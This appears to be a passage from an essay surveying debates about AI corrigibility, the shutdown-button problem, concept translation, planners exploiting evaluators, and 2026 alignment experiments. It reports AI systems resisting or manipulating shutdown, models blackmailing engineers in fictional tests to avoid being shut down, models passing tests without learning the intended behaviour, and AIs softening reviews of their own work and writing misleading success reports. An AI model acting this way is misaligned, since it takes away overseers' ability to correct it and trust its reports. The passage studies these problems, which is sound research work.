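*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from the supplement. They expect training for corrigibility to produce brittle substitutes that look right in training but go badly wrong in a more powerful system. They also argue that solving hard problems is largely a matter of getting around obstacles, and that an AI would use the same kind of thinking to get around a programmer's safeguards. They therefore think that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably damage one quality or the other.

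*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* supports this with a puzzle that MIRI worked on for years. An AI has one utility function, U₁, that rewards it for following instructions, and another, U₂, that rewards it for shutting down cleanly. It should switch from U₁ to U₂ when someone presses a button. If the AI cares only about U₁ before the button is pressed, it will try to keep people away from the button to prevent the switch.

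The obvious fix is to design the AI from the start to maximize U₁, which rewards working, if nobody presses the shutdown button, and U₂, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. But if the AI expects to score 10 by working and 6 by shutting down, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the designers rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 10, the AI no longer has a reason to prefer either outcome. But if a setback then reduces the value of working to 7, the AI can gain 3 points by frightening somebody into pressing the button.

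MIRI held workshops with mathematicians on the problem, and nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that messier versions of the same difficulty will appear in real systems. Carlsmith thinks the research focused too narrowly on agents that maximize a fixed function. An AI that checked whether its current action follows its instructions wouldn't compare the value of a world where someone presses the button with the value of one where nobody does.

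The puzzle is good evidence that developers can't make a maximizer corrigible just by adjusting its rewards. It is much weaker evidence about Carlsmith's kind of AI, but he hasn't shown that training can produce a powerful planner of that kind. One reader of his essay expected that it wouldn't, because an AI working towards a goal would treat an order to stop as an obstacle, and a rule against resisting would be a superficial constraint on its planning instead of part of it.

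### If concepts don't translate

An AI can follow an instruction only if it has concepts that correspond to the words. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from differing views on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. To see what Yudkowsky's view implies, Wentworth imagines a world where the hypothesis fails so badly that nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into an AI's internal terms.

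The plan in "Alignment By Default" requires pointing the AI at human values, which is then impossible. The AI can't follow instructions either, because it can't represent what they mean. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would do so by its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that takes fewer resources and also fits the concept. Corrigibility would remain possible only if it were natural enough for even a very alien mind to share. Wentworth would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world, and he gives about 10–20% to Yudkowsky being basically right about this.

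Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap, and that an AI might well have a distinct concept of an electron. He expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them. For example, people find things easy or hard to understand, but an AI may have nothing like effort and therefore no such category. He thinks corrigibility and human values both depend heavily on the mind in this way.

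Replies from two other commenters weaken this argument. One asked whether two people, whose brains also differ, would misunderstand each other just as dangerously. Anyone who answers that AIs differ from us more still has to show that the difference is large enough to matter. The other pointed out that an AI can learn to predict what people find easy to understand without finding it easy itself, just as a person could learn what an alien species finds easy.

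Wentworth shows that an AI that follows instructions still needs to share concepts with humans, but not that those concepts must match as exactly as they would for an AI that maximizes values. He describes a total failure to translate between the AI's concepts and human ones, but calls this an oversimplification. In practice, he expects a faithful translation to exist but be very long, so training would have to be very precise to instil it. Some translations may be much shorter than others. "Don't copy yourself to another computer" has a plainer meaning than "do what people value", and developers can check far more easily whether an AI has understood it. Carlsmith similarly expects many of the worst kinds of behaviour to be easy to identify and forbid in advance.

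Separately, neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky expects current training methods to aim an AI reliably at a chosen concept, even if the AI has that concept.

### A planner that searches for its own mistakes

If Wentworth is right that rough proxies fail under heavy optimization, a safety property has to withstand a search for its weak points. In an online discussion, a questioner asked who would do the searching. Users try to trick chatbots, but an AI that tries to break its own safety rules has already gone wrong in some other way.

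The most common answer was that the AI's own planning finds the errors, without malice. If one part of a system proposes plans and another part scores them, the search for high scores will find the scorer's errors. One commenter compared this to players of a fantasy game who discover that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a healing potion into an enormous explosion. The players aren't the designer's enemies, but they still ruin the battle he planned.

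Others objected that a planner isn't a separate agent with its own agenda. A clever enough argument could probably subvert a person's values, but people keep their values because they don't go looking for that argument. If a genie offered you a book it had written to be as convincing as possible, you would have good reason not to read it.

Turner extends this objection to a whole family of designs. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about plans that she would judge to be hard work. At first, both boys behave well. But as the second boy becomes cleverer, he discovers quirks in his mother's judgment. Perhaps she rates a plan more highly if it involves spending time near a teacher she likes. Eventually he finds some argument or string of symbols that makes her approve of anything, and he stops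 studying. The first boy has no reason to look for this, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

According to Turner, an AI that searches for plans an evaluator will rate highly is like the second boy, even if the evaluator is a simulation of very wise people. He is about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that can withstand a planner of similar intelligence. He notes that the design fails for goals as simple as planting flowers, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause. A person who loves pink diamonds and another who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that wanted high ratings for diamond production probably wouldn't make any.

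Turner also rejects the idea that a smart agent must consider every possible plan. An agent that did so would consider the plans most likely to mislead it, so it would have to spend effort guarding against its own search. A sensible agent would decide which plans are worth thinking about and leave many others unexamined. Quantilizers also limit the search, but by a fixed rule, whereas Turner's agent would have to recognize for itself where its judgment is unreliable.

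A critic granted Turner the point about self-deception but called it a minor victory. An AI whose concept of a diamond also covers some worthless lookalike could fill the universe with lookalikes without fooling itself, because it values them. The AI forester that plants shrubs makes this sort of mistake. Turner's design removes the incentive to search for errors in an evaluator, but it does not fix errors in the AI's own concept of its goal.

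The danger of an exploitable error also depends on which system has it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, argues that a well-aligned AI with exploitable flaws isn't necessarily dangerous. The main risk it identifies is flaws in the helper systems that developers use to train or check the main AI, which may have both the ability and the incentive to exploit them. It rates popular alignment methods by this risk and finds at least some risk in all of them. The AI monitors in Carlsmith's plan would be such helper systems.

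### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Developers can train an AI only in situations where its mistakes are survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it has more options. Carlsmith thinks the difference between training and use could be much smaller. Developers could make an AI more intelligent while it has no way to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it during use on a random sample of its work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks were in the sample, the tasks on which it could misbehave unnoticed would look the same to it as the ones used for training.

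An AI that follows instructions reduces the problem only if people can judge its work and it isn't behaving well just to mislead them. Carlsmith is very worried about both conditions. He thinks the approach might work, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people. He hopes earlier AIs will help researchers find a better method.

The most relevant experiments concern how far good behaviour spreads beyond the training cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found a year earlier, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the behaviour came from the model's initial training on text, and later training hadn't removed it because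 that training consisted of conversations without tool use.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on examples of good responses reduced its rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma helped as much as training on 85 million tokens of material that closely resembled the test. Anthropic's announcement, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

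This supports Carlsmith's argument, since a model that learned to advise other people also behaved better when it faced a choice itself. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score without improving its results in separate audits. A model can therefore learn to pass a test of good behaviour without learning the intended concept.

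Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the safety organization Redwood Research describes some everyday failures. When AIs start other copies to review their work, they sometimes give instructions that make the reviews less critical. They also sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer they accomplished something they didn't. Redwood's tentative explanation for the weak reviews is that the models learned a general tendency to play down problems.

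These failures are mostly harmless so far, and they fit Carlsmith's claim that imperfect generalization needn't be catastrophic. But we can't learn much about far stronger optimization from them or from Anthropic's successes. In the blackmail tests, researchers wrote the scenarios, and the models weren't searching a million plans for one that their scruples failed to rule out. The AI in the table above breaks its rule 0.1% of the time when it considers 100 plans. Someone who tested it this way 500 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures, but it would break the rule almost every time if it considered a million plans.
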